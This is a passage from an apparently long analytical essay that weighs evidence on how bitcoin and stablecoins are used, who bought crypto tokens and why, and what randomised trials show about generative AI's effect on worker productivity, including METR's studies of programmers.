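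### Illegal use

Buying illegal drugs with bitcoin still counts as using it. In the pricing model of Biais and colleagues, any advantage bitcoin has over ordinary money helps support its price, including an advantage to criminals.

Estimates of illegal bitcoin use differ widely. *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2018) estimated that illegal use made up 46% of bitcoin transactions, worth around $76 billion a year, and involved about a quarter of bitcoin users. Makarov and Schoar's figure is less than 3%, even though it includes gambling.

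Foley and colleagues' figure of 46% is higher than Makarov and Schoar's 3% partly because Foley and colleagues left out transactions with exchanges to focus on payments for goods and services. If 3 of every 100 bitcoins go to illegal activity and gambling, and 80 involve exchanges, leaving out the exchanges raises the share from 3% to 15%. The 46% is also a share of transactions, whereas the 3% is a share of the amount of bitcoin moved, so many small drug purchases would count for more in the first figure.

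The most serious disagreement is about classifying owners as illegal based on whom they transact with. Foley and colleagues counted an owner as illegal if most of its transactions were with owners they had already counted as illegal, and then repeated the process. Makarov and Schoar object that this includes the short-lived addresses criminals use to hide money, so one drug payment can count several times as it moves through them.

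The lower figure is probably a better guide to how much of Bitcoin's activity is illegal, but it misses activity by unidentified criminals. For 2020, Makarov and Schoar could trace more than $1.6 billion to dark net markets and services, about $550 million to scams and about $16 million to ransoms. The payments from victims of scams and ransoms show that bitcoin is useful to criminals, but any measure of its benefit to users in general should subtract the victims' losses.

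### Getting around capital controls

Some governments limit how much money people can move into or out of the country. Graf von Luckner and colleagues looked for people using bitcoin to get around these capital controls. They had data on 128 million trades from March 2017 to May 2022 on LocalBitcoins and Paxful, two websites where people bought bitcoin from one another in 163 national currencies.

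On 15 March 2021, someone on LocalBitcoins traded 0.01157996 bitcoin for 700 US dollars. Forty-six minutes later, someone traded exactly the same amount of bitcoin for Venezuelan bolivars. The most likely explanation is that somebody briefly used bitcoin to move $700 between dollars and bolivars.

Graf von Luckner and colleagues searched for pairs of trades like this made within five hours of each other. They ignored common trade sizes, such as 0.1 bitcoin, and subtracted the number of matches they would expect by chance. At least 11% of the trades were part of such a transfer, and about 90% of the transfers crossed a border, based on Paxful's data on traders' locations. Nigeria, Ghana, Venezuela and Argentina, which all had strict controls, featured prominently.

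The true share on these websites was probably higher, because the method misses anyone who split the amount or waited a day. But people who wanted to move money abroad had good reason to choose these websites, so the figure does not apply to bitcoin trading as a whole. The amounts were also small, with all 128 million trades totalling $19 billion. If the matched trades were of average size, 11% would be about $2 billion, and because each transfer takes two trades, people moved only about $1 billion in five years. Graf von Luckner and colleagues argue that such uses are a fundamental part of bitcoin's value, but they accept that their work cannot estimate how much value these uses add.

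LocalBitcoins closed in 2023, and people who want dollars can now buy stablecoins and avoid bitcoin's price swings. Reuter (2025), in *Decrypting Crypto*, estimated which of five regions stablecoin users live in from their wallet names, the exchanges they dealt with and the hours when they were active. His estimates were correct 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 2024, stablecoin flows equalled 7.7% of GDP in Latin America and the Caribbean and 6.7% in Africa and the Middle East, the highest shares in the world. More stablecoins left North America when other currencies weakened against the dollar. This is consistent with people buying them to protect their savings, although Reuter's totals also include money used to trade other tokens.

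### Stablecoins as payment

The best recent evidence that people use tokens for ordinary payments also comes from stablecoins, though their total supply doesn't measure payments. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* puts that supply at more than $300 billion, up from less than $30 billion in 2020. *Understanding Stablecoins* (Bechara, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) attributes the doubling of supply over the previous two years to crypto trading. Traders use stablecoins to move in and out of other tokens without going back to a bank. *Stablecoins on the rise* (Aerts, Lambert and Reinhold, 2025) reports that around 80% of trades on centralised exchanges involve stablecoins.

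Batra, Zevin and colleagues (2026), in *Stablecoin Payments*, tried to separate payments from other transfers. They began with about $62 trillion of transfers in 2025 and removed about $50 trillion that came from bots or from software moving coins internally. They also removed $7.5 trillion of intermediate steps, since swapping one token for another can set off several transfers. They sorted the remaining $4.2 trillion by wallet behaviour. For example, regular one-way payments to the same few recipients look like a company paying its suppliers.

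| Apparent purpose | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment and trading | $1,500 billion |
| Unclear | $950 billion |
| Exchanges moving coins between their own wallets | $700 billion |
| Payments between people or businesses | $350–550 billion |
| Customers' deposits to and withdrawals from exchanges | $400 billion |
| Trading and lending through software on a blockchain | $100 billion |

Payments were therefore less than 1% of the original total and around a tenth of the cleaned total. McKinsey, working with a different data company, estimated payments at about $390 billion for the same year, or 0.02% of payments worldwide. Of this, $226 billion was between businesses and $90 billion was wages and remittances. If all of the $90 billion crossed a border, it would be 7.5% of the world's cross-border wages and remittances, which is not trivial for such a young technology. Spending on cards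 linked to stablecoins was only $4.5 billion.

The totals are similar, but McKinsey found that payments between businesses grew by 733% in a year, whereas Batra and colleagues found growth of 65%. They could not classify $950 billion, and if half of that was payment, their total would roughly double. However, their business payments seem to include transfers between subsidiaries of the same company, which are useful but are not purchases.

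The geographic estimates are also puzzling. McKinsey traces less than $1 billion of payments to senders in Latin America and less than $1 billion to senders in Africa, yet Reuter found stablecoins most important relative to the economy in these two regions. People there may mostly be receiving, saving or trading stablecoins. One of the two methods may also be assigning many wallets to the wrong region.

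Aerts and colleagues, writing for the European Central Bank, say there is no concrete evidence that people systematically use stablecoins for remittances. They estimate that only about 0.5% of stablecoin volume consists of transfers under $250 by real users. That limit excludes many remittances and almost every payment between businesses.

According to Fortune (2026), consumers in North America have little reason to start using stablecoins soon, and businesses also face an obstacle. A large company may be willing to pay in digital dollars, but its small supplier in Brazil still has to pay staff and rent in reais.

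### Lending on blockchains

People can also borrow on a blockchain without a bank. A borrower might lock up $150 worth of ether in a program and borrow $100 in stablecoins that other users have deposited. If the ether falls too far in value, the program sells it to repay the lenders. Borrowers do not have to identify themselves or get anyone's approval. Aave, the largest such service, held tens of billions of dollars in deposits in 2025.

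This is real use, and the lenders earn interest. But borrowers have to own more than they borrow, so these loans do little for a family without savings or a new business with nothing to pledge. They suit people who already own tokens and want cash without selling them. Some borrowers speculate by using the cash to buy more tokens. If someone sends borrowed stablecoins to an exchange, the ledger does not show whether they then buy ether or withdraw dollars to repair a roof.

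### Purpose and benefit

Even a perfect ledger would not show why a payment was made. A $500 transfer from Miami to Lagos looks the same whether it is wages, a gift, a bribe or someone moving their own savings.

The ledger also doesn't show how much the payment helped. If the fee was $1 and the sender's only alternative was a money-transfer company charging 6%, the stablecoin saved them $29. If a free banking app would have worked just as well, using the stablecoin cost them an extra $1. The benefit may be largest for someone who never makes a transfer. A saver in Argentina who holds stablecoins for a year while the peso loses half its value gains a great deal, but appears on the ledger only twice, when buying and when selling. A bot that moves the same $1,000 back and forth all day adds far more to the volume.

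Household surveys can record what people use cryptocurrency for. The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), part of its yearly survey of American households, found that 9% of adults had bought cryptocurrency or held it as an investment in the previous year, while 2% had used it to pay for something or send money to friends or family. The survey took place in October 2025 (Fed Communities, *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025*), the month of bitcoin's record price.

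The share who invested in cryptocurrency fell from 11% in 2021 to 7% in 2023 and then recovered, while the share who used it to buy something stayed at 1% or 2%. In a separate payment diary cited by the Federal Reserve, 0.3% of adults had paid with cryptocurrency in the past month, so most people who pay with it do so rarely. The household survey takes place online, so its figures may be too high.

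The most common main reason for paying in crypto was that the recipient preferred it (26%). Others were speed (19%), privacy (17%) and lower cost (14%). Only 6% of adults without a bank account used crypto for payments, though that was three times the share among adults with one.

Crypto can also make fraud worse. Of the adults who reported a fraud involving crypto, 65% lost money they did not get back, compared with 31% for debit card fraud. Blockchain payments are hard to reverse, which helps both honest sellers and thieves.

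### El Salvador

People may have been waiting for others to use bitcoin before using it themselves, as with the telephone, so low use does not prove that it is a bad way to pay. El Salvador tried to solve this problem nationwide. On 7 September 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, alongside the US dollar, which it had used since 2001. The law let people pay taxes in bitcoin and required every business to accept it.

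The government also launched Chivo Wallet, a phone app that held bitcoin and dollars and converted between them without a fee. Citizens who downloaded it could get $30 in bitcoin, almost four days' minimum wage for a farm worker. They could not withdraw the bonus as cash until they had transferred it to another Chivo user. For a while, drivers who paid with the app also got cheaper petrol.

Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2022), in *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?*, surveyed 1,800 households in person in February 2022, because a phone or internet survey would have missed the people least able to use the Chivo app. About 68% of adults had heard of Chivo, and just over half had tried to download it, mainly for the bonus. The first month accounted for 40% of downloads, and there were almost none in 2022. Only about 20% of adults kept using the app after spending the bonus, and fewer than 10%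 kept using it for bitcoin. A fifth of early downloaders had not spent the bonus, according to NBER's *El Salvador's Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender*.

Chivo users had dollars and bitcoin in the same app, with no fees for either. The median person who kept using the app sent one payment a month in dollars and none in bitcoin. An awkward app could explain why people stopped using Chivo, but not why those who kept using it preferred dollars.

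Among people who knew about Chivo but never tried to download it, the most common reason was a preference for cash, followed by a lack of trust. When asked about bitcoin, more than half of respondents said they did not understand or trust it, and fewer than 10% mentioned its price swings. Alvarez and colleagues suspect that privacy was also a concern, because Chivo required personal details and cash does not, but many people may have just found cash easier. The most active users tended to be young, educated men with bank accounts, although the government had hoped to reach people without them.

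Only about 20% of businesses accepted bitcoin, although the law required it. Bitcoin made up 4.9% of sales across all businesses, and 88% of businesses with bitcoin sales converted the money into dollars. About 5% of people had paid taxes through Chivo, and 3% had used it to receive bitcoin from abroad, although some households get more than 60% of their income from relatives overseas.

Chivo had network effects, but its network did not keep growing. A person was about 25 percentage points more likely to try Chivo if all their close friends and relatives had downloaded it than if none had. Alvarez and colleagues also asked what people would pay for Chivo's free services. The median answer was $1 to withdraw $100 from a Chivo cash machine and five cents to convert bitcoin into dollars. Bitcoin machines elsewhere charged about 8.5% on average. For most people, then, the benefit was smaller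 than the usual cost of providing the service.

The survey took place only five months after the launch, and bitcoin had to compete with the dollar, which people already trusted. A similar experiment in Venezuela might have gone better. El Salvador's government later agreed to scale back its bitcoin policy in return for a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund, and in January 2025 the legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary for businesses and stopped people from paying taxes in it. The government continued to announce purchases of bitcoin for its reserves.

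## Who bought crypto assets and why: trading records and investor surveys

Few people use tokens for payments, but investors have paid high prices for them, even before anyone could use them for anything. Records from token sales, phone apps and brokerage accounts give some idea of who these buyers were, and surveys suggest what they were thinking.

### Selling tokens before the product exists

In an initial coin offering (ICO), a project sells tokens to the public over the internet, usually to pay for building the service where people will later spend them. The project publishes a plan called a white paper, and buyers send bitcoin or ether in return for tokens. Mastercoin raised about $500,000 this way in 2013. In 2015 Ethereum introduced a standard format that made new tokens easy to issue, and the number of ICOs went from 9 that year to 74 in 2016 and more than 1,000 in 2017, according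 to Benedetti and Kostovetsky (2018), in *Digital Tulips?*

People who buy shares in a start-up usually wait years before they can sell them on a stock exchange. Anthropic's first backers invested in 2021, and the company listed in November 2026. Tokens that reached a crypto exchange started trading a median of 16 days after their sale ended. Token buyers could therefore profit long before anyone knew whether the product would work, as long as other people were keen to buy.

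Benedetti and Kostovetsky combined data from five websites that tracked ICOs with their own searches for early sales the websites had missed. They found 2,390 sales completed by the end of April 2018, which raised about $12 billion. The typical project had opened its Twitter account only three months before its sale. Tokens that started trading within 60 days opened at an average of 179% above the sale price. But only about a quarter of all projects had been listed on an exchange, so the average return depends heavily on how one counts the rest.

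| Sales included | Average return, same amount in each sale | Average return, weighted by money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 416 whose tokens traded within 60 days | 179% | 173% |
| The same, plus 471 that raised money but did not trade in that time, counted as total losses | 31% | 90% |
| The same, plus 732 that reported no money raised and did not trade, also counted as total losses | −28% | 90% |

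The 90% figure is probably the best guide to what a typical dollar earned, because projects that never reached an exchange had usually raised little. A few very large returns also pull up the averages. In a slightly broader group of tokens that reached an exchange, the average return was 246% and the median was 21%.

Prices kept rising after trading began, and in the first 30 days tokens beat the rest of the crypto market by an average of 48%. But the data end in spring 2018, so only tokens that had started trading by about November 2017, just before the peak of the boom, could have a six-month record. Bitcoin fell from almost $20,000 that December to under $4,000 a year later, and many buyers who held on to their tokens must have done much worse than these averages.

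Benedetti and Kostovetsky counted projects as active if they were still tweeting in the fifth month after the sale, and only 44.2% were. However, many of the projects that had stopped tweeting had never reported raising any money, and among projects whose tokens traded, only 16% had stopped. Tweeting is also much easier than building a product, so these figures may overstate how many projects were still active.

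Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2020), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, used a better measure of activity, the number of people a project employed. They studied more than 1,500 ICOs that together raised $12.9 billion, and found that listing a token on an exchange led the project to employ more people later. The resale market therefore helped some projects grow as well as helping buyers speculate, but a project can hire many programmers without making anything people want to use.

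Benedetti and Kostovetsky also found that a token with twice as many Twitter followers tended to have about 2.3 times the market value. They see this as a sign of network effects. But most of the platforms were still only ideas that nobody could use yet, so their followers were more likely to be potential buyers.

Some sellers took advantage of the excitement. The organisers of a Vietnamese pyramid scheme raised $650 million through an ICO and disappeared. More often, founders pretended to work on a project while slowly abandoning it and keeping most of the money. China and South Korea banned ICOs in late 2017.

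### Rising prices and new buyers

Auer, Cornelli and colleagues (2022), in *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices*, studied the use of more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries between August 2015 and June 2022. Average daily users rose from about 119,000 to a peak of more than 32 million. When the price of bitcoin was 1% higher, there were about 1% more daily users, and rises in users followed rises in price by about two months.

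Bitcoin's price and the number of users both grew enormously over six years, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. New users might also have pushed up the price. Auer and colleagues therefore looked at two events that lowered the price for other reasons. In May 2021, China announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining. The price fell 39% within about three weeks, and the inflow of new users outside China dropped 30%. In January 2022, unrest in Kazakhstan shut down many miners there. The price fell 19%, and the inflow of users outside Kazakhstan dropped 15%.

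This is good evidence that prices affect how many people join, but it isn't conclusive. Someone in Canada who read that China was cracking down on bitcoin might have decided not to buy, whatever the price, for fear that Canada would do the same. The Kazakh case is more convincing because riots over fuel prices are little guide to how other governments will treat bitcoin.

The price and the number of users also affect each other. In monthly data from 57 countries, an unexpected 15% rise in the price increased the number of users by about 3%, and an unexpected 12% rise in users increased the price by about 6%. Based on these initial effects alone, a 15% price rise brings in 3% more users, who push the price up by another 1.5%, and each further step is much smaller. That would amplify a boom but not keep it going. The feedback may be stronger over a longer period, because the number of users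 kept growing for seven months after the price rise.

Han (2023) modelled this kind of feedback. Investors in the model do not fully understand the market, so they learn from past prices. When a coin does unexpectedly well, they conclude that it offers a high return for its risk and invest more of their money in it, which raises the price further. The model reproduces many features of crypto markets, but Han fitted it to those markets, and the belief-driven models of Biais and colleagues also produce booms and crashes without news about use.

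Auer and colleagues found that the link between price and new users of crypto exchanges remained after they controlled for the number of active bitcoin addresses, transactions and payments. Greater use of the network therefore does not fully explain the link, which counts against the claim that investors respond to measured use, at least for these new users.

About 40% of the users were men under 35. Auer and colleagues report that young men were much more sensitive to the price than other groups, which they take as a sign of speculation because young men tend to be more willing to take risks. But they measured the response in numbers of users, so bigger groups naturally had bigger responses. Young men accounted for about 41% of the total response, almost the same as their share of users, so the figures do not show that an individual young man was more likely to react than anyone else.

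### How much did small investors lose?

App data don't include people's actual profits, so Auer and colleagues estimated them. They found that 73% of users had downloaded their first app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, above its October 2022 price. Anyone in this group who bought bitcoin on the day of the download and kept it had lost money by then. If users had instead bought $100 of bitcoin every month, 81% would have lost money, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 they had invested.

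These estimates depend on the date. When bitcoin set its record in October 2025, everyone who had bought by mid-2022 and never sold was in profit. By December 2026, the price was again below what those who bought near the 2021 peak had paid. Many people had presumably sold in the meantime, often at a loss. The estimates are stronger evidence that most users entered the market when prices were high than that three quarters of them lost money overall.

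Small investors may also have bought from large ones at bad times. Cornelli and colleagues found that in the days after TerraUSD and FTX collapsed in 2022, holdings fell at addresses with more than 1,000 bitcoins and rose at those with less than one. They conclude that large investors probably cashed out at the expense of small ones. However, exchanges keep many customers' coins together in large addresses. When FTX failed, frightened customers of other exchanges moved coins to their own wallets, which would have produced the same pattern without anyone buying or selling.

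### Selling winning stocks and holding winning coins

*Are Cryptos Different?* (Kogan, Makarov and colleagues, 2023) examines trading records from 2015 to 2019 for 200,000 accounts on eToro, an online broker where customers could trade shares, gold and cryptocurrencies. Most account holders were small investors, with an average balance of a little under $1,000. They typically held a coin for 12 days and a share for 7.

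Suppose an investor has $200 in one asset and $800 in others, and the first asset rises by 50%. It now makes up 27% of the account instead of 20%, and the investor would have to sell $80 of it to get back to 20%. When a stock or gold rose, the eToro customers typically sold so much of it that it became a smaller part of their account than before the rise. But they mostly did nothing when a coin rose or fell, so a coin that rose became a larger part of the account.

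The same people traded the two kinds of asset differently, so the difference can't come from crypto attracting a different sort of person. Age, income and wealth made little difference either. Kogan and colleagues then tested several other explanations:

- If customers had simply forgotten about their coins, those who had traded in the past week should have behaved differently. They did not.
- If high trading fees discouraged people from selling coins, removing the fees on shares should have made people trade shares more actively. eToro removed them in 18 countries in 2019, and customers did not adjust their shareholdings any more than before.
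- If people held coins because they had never seen a crash, they should have changed their behaviour after early 2018. They did not.
- Companies publish earnings and bitcoin has none, which might explain why people judge shares differently. But gold has no earnings, and customers sold it when it rose.

Kogan and colleagues suggest that investors treat a rise in a coin's price as a sign that more people will adopt it. If a bank is more likely to offer bitcoin to its customers after the price has doubled, then a higher price is a reason to expect further gains. Investors have no reason to think this way about gold, which people adopted thousands of years ago. This explanation fits the model of Cong and colleagues, in which expected growth in users raises a token's price.

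The main problem with this explanation is that nobody asked the eToro customers what they thought. The researchers reached it by ruling out others, and a simpler one remains. Crypto enthusiasts online often urge each other to "hodl", a misspelling of "hold" that became a slogan for never selling. An investor who followed this advice would trade in the same way without any theory of adoption. The sample is also unusual because everyone in it had followed another trader on eToro. In addition, eToro often used contracts that paid the change in price in cash, so some customers may never have owned a coin they could spend.

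### What buyers believed

*Investors' Beliefs and Asset Prices* (Benetton and Compiani, 2020) draws direct evidence of beliefs from three surveys. One asked roughly 3,000 American consumers a year how they pay for things, another asked almost 15,000 people in Europe, the United States and Australia about their finances, and the third covered customers of a trading platform. People who were younger, had lower incomes or had less education were more likely to be optimistic about crypto prices. Among the platform's customers, those who had bought their first coins most recently tended to be the most optimistic.

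American consumers who expected prices to rise were about two percentage points more likely to own bitcoin, a large difference when only about 1% of all consumers owned any. The difference remained after Benetton and Compiani controlled for people's use of cryptocurrency for payments.

They then built a market model to estimate how much these beliefs affected prices. Without the people who bought their first cryptocurrency in 2018, bitcoin would have been about $3,500, or roughly 30%, cheaper that January. If earlier buyers had taken the newcomers' places, it would have been only about $1,000 cheaper. So most of the newcomers' effect came from the extra money they brought, and less than a third from their greater optimism. A later version of the study attributed about 38% of the price rise during the December 2017 boom to newer investors, according to Chicago Booth's *The Bitcoin Market Isn't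 Irrational*.

These estimates have two weaknesses. The newcomers may have become optimistic after buying, since people who have just bought something have a reason to say it is a good investment. The model also relies partly on the price of computer parts used for mining to separate the effect of coin prices on demand from the effect of demand on coin prices. This requires the price of parts to be independent of demand for coins, but in 2017 high coin prices made mining so profitable that miners bought up graphics cards and made them more expensive.

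Chicago Booth discloses that Ripple, a company closely tied to the token XRP, helped fund the research. In one of the study's simulations, XRP would gain value if investors worried more about bitcoin's energy use. This doesn't affect the findings about late buyers.

Weber, Candia and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Even Crypto, Bro?*, used repeated surveys of American households and found that crypto owners were more likely than others to be young, white, male and libertarian. Owners expected much higher returns from crypto than non-owners did, and thought it was safer. Buyers who thought this way may not have felt they were speculating, even if they hoped to sell at a higher price. As before, it is hard to tell whether these beliefs led people to buy or grew afterwards.

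### Did Tether support the price?

Some of the demand for bitcoin may not have come from investors who believed in it. Tether is a stablecoin whose issuer has the same owners as Bitfinex, a crypto exchange. If the issuer created tokens without receiving dollars for them, someone could use those tokens to buy bitcoin and raise its price.

Griffin and Shams (2020), in *Is Bitcoin Really Untethered?*, examined the Bitcoin and Tether ledgers from March 2017 to March 2018. They found that a single large account holder on Bitfinex bought bitcoin with Tether after bitcoin's price had fallen, especially when Tether's issuer had just created new tokens, and that the price then tended to rise. In a 2018 draft, they linked half of bitcoin's rise over the year to the hours with especially heavy purchases, which made up less than 1% of all hours. They also found that bitcoin's price tended to fall at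 the end of months in which the issuer had created many tokens. They suggest that the issuer was selling bitcoin to raise dollars for its month-end reserve statements.

Tether rejected the accusation. A large trader who bought after every fall in a rising market would also have seen prices recover. A 2018 study by Wang Chun Wei found that the creation of new Tether tokens did not predict bitcoin's returns. Richard Lyons and Ganesh Viswanath-Natraj found that the issuer tended to create tokens when Tether was trading above a dollar, as one would expect if customers were buying new tokens for a dollar each and selling them for slightly more.

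These replies weaken the idea that every new batch of Tether pushed bitcoin up. They are less effective against Griffin and Shams' main evidence, which is about when one account holder spent the tokens, not when Tether issued them. In 2021 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined Tether $41 million for misleading claims about its reserves. It found that Tether had held enough dollars to back its tokens on only 27.6% of days in a sample from 2016 to 2018. This finding makes the accusation of manipulation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because tokens can be issued without enough reserves and still not be used to manipulate bitcoin.

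Someone may well have supported bitcoin's price in 2017 by buying it, as traders whose activity looked suspicious may have done earlier on Mt. Gox. But this can't explain why bitcoin reached far higher prices in 2021 and 2025. The purchases could at most have started a rise that attracted other buyers.

### Cheap money and borrowing

Low interest rates encourage riskier investment, and they probably helped crypto in 2021, when American rates were close to zero. But the Federal Reserve raised rates three times in 2017, the year of the ICO boom, and bitcoin set its 2025 record when rates were around 4%. Cornelli and colleagues cite a study by Gianluca Benigno and Carlo Rosa, who found that bitcoin did not react to economic or monetary news, though a slower effect could still exist. Even so, low rates do not explain why people chose tokens over other risky investments.

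Borrowing can make both booms and crashes bigger. Someone who put up $30 and borrowed $70 to buy $100 of bitcoin would have lost the full $30 in the 39% fall of May 2021. Lenders usually sell the coins before that happens, which pushes the price down further. Neither app downloads nor surveys of beliefs show how much people borrowed. In any case, people need some other reason to want a coin before they borrow to buy it.

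### Gambling and distrust of banks

In a survey by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that Auer and colleagues cite, one of the main reasons people gave for buying crypto was "as a gamble that could make or lose money". ICO sellers may also have benefited from this willingness to gamble. The median token cost $0.30, and some investors like assets with a low unit price because they can own a lot of them.

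Kogan and colleagues tested whether people trade coins differently because coins resemble lottery tickets, with a small chance of a huge gain. Some shares also resemble lottery tickets, such as those of young companies with very volatile prices. The eToro customers were only slightly more willing to hold on to these shares after a rise than to other shares. This is evidence that a taste for lotteries does not explain why they held on to coins that had risen, though they may still have bought the coins to gamble.

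Crypto's supporters often say that people buy it because they distrust banks and governments. Auer and colleagues found that rising prices attracted more new users in countries with more corruption and weaker regulation, which fits this explanation. Rising prices also attracted more new users in countries with more bank branches and more users of ordinary payment apps. This might suggest that distrust is not the main reason, but it is not a fair test, because people usually need a bank account to send money to an exchange.

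These results concern how people react to prices, so they could leave out people who buy bitcoin at any price because their own currency is collapsing. The traders in Venezuela and Nigeria who used bitcoin to get around capital controls probably had little interest in its past returns. But there were too few of these buyers to account for hundreds of millions of app downloads.

### A reasonable bet

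People might also buy a token because they think it has a small chance of becoming very valuable. Suppose an investor believes bitcoin has a 5% chance of rising 50-fold and will otherwise become worthless. On average, each dollar would turn into $2.50. It could be sensible for this investor to put 1% of their savings into bitcoin, though putting in everything would be reckless.

*The Cryptocurrency Participation Puzzle* examines how much crypto an investor with a broad portfolio of American shares should hold, given different beliefs about crypto's average return. Investors have good reasons to avoid a large holding, but holding exactly none is much harder to justify, because an optimist should own a little and a pessimist should make a small bet against it. The puzzle is therefore why some people take no position at all.

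Past returns offer this explanation some support. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class*, conclude that crypto's returns so far have been broadly similar to those of traditional markets after adjusting for risk. They also find that information from blockchains helps drive prices, so prices are at least partly connected to network activity.

Most of an asset's buyers can lose money even if its price rises overall. If one person buys a coin at $100, nine people buy it at $1,000, and the price then falls to $500, the coin is worth five times its starting price, but nine of the ten buyers have lost half their money. The app data suggest that most crypto buyers, like these nine, bought after a price rise and lost money.

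The timing of purchases also counts against the reasonable-bet explanation. If the chance of wide adoption stays the same, a coin is a worse bet after its price has doubled, yet that is when most people bought. Buying then made sense only if the higher price was good evidence of future adoption, which Kogan and colleagues think investors believe. But when most buyers are reacting to the price, a rise is mainly evidence that other people have been reacting to it too.

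Later adopters were mostly other investors, since the share of Americans who pay with cryptocurrency barely changed between 2021 and 2025. This is disappointing for people who bought tokens because they expected others to spend them, but it matters less to those who bought bitcoin as digital gold, because a store of value depends more on people holding it than on people spending it.

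## What generative AI does for its users: randomised experiments

Randomised experiments are the most direct evidence of generative AI's stand-alone utility. Researchers can give a chatbot to some people, withhold it from others and compare their work. The comparison involves no asset price, and the chatbot can do well even if nobody outside the experiment has it. Someone who buys a token because they expect wide adoption is betting on what other people will do, which is harder to test.

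In the best studies of what generative AI does for its users, researchers decide at random who gets the tool. People who take up AI by choice may be more ambitious than those who don't, or better with computers, and might have worked faster anyway. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference in their work probably comes from the tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews randomised trials of coding assistants and of software that writes up doctors' consultations or advises on clinical decisions.

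### The early trials

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a random half use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average. Quality rose by 18%, according to the published abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). Two weeks later, people who had used ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs.

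*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. It suggested replies, which workers could ignore, and ran on a version of GPT-3, according to the summary *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026). Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. This was not a randomised trial, so the comparison is fair only if the teams that got the assistant first were not already about to improve.

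The least experienced support workers became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

The largest early evidence on programmers comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al.), which combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Of the 4,867 programmers in the trials, a randomly chosen subset got an assistant that suggested code as they typed, and they completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true gain of about 6% to 46%.

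*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that these are all first-generation tools, which only complete text or answer in a chat. Many programmers now use agents, AI systems that carry out jobs with many steps, such as finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. The percentages from the earlier tools are a poor guide to what agents can do.

### Slower with AI, without noticing

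Counting completed tasks can mislead, because a programmer with an AI tool might split one change into several. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance. The researchers, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on the projects in the trial. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long they would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

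The programmers worked on 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on jobs where they could use AI.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. On a job that would take two hours without AI, they would think they had saved 24 minutes when they had lost about 23. Experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

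This result is even stranger because programmers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to, so anyone who knew when it helped should not have been slower on average. They might have accepted slower work because AI made it less tiring, which would also be a benefit, but their own estimates suggest they did not know AI was slowing them down.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and reviewers held contributions to a high standard. One participant, who writes the blog domenic.me, worked on a project that tries to build most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. People with years of experience on such a project need less help with it. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is not useful elsewhere, and a sample of 16 people would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

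### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the estimates favoured AI.

| Group | Change in time when AI was available | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
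| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone are compatible with AI making no difference. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some jobs they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

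Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten equally long jobs and makes no difference to the other five. The true saving in total time is 25%. If the programmer keeps three of the jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers lost less money by refusing. One programmer finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running and could not tell how much time to report. In its February progress report, METR (2026) concluded that recent models probably speed programmers up materially, but that the method is no longer reliable.

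It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed task. It could also randomly assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or for none. That would prevent people from holding back individual tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to sign up.

The refusals are evidence that AI is useful. People who turn down $50 an hour for work on their own projects, because they would have to do half of it without AI, must value AI a good deal for its use, since they have nothing to resell. They may still be wrong about how much time it saves. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when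 developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. The survey respondents and the trial's developers did different work, and value is not the same as speed. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

### Law and office work

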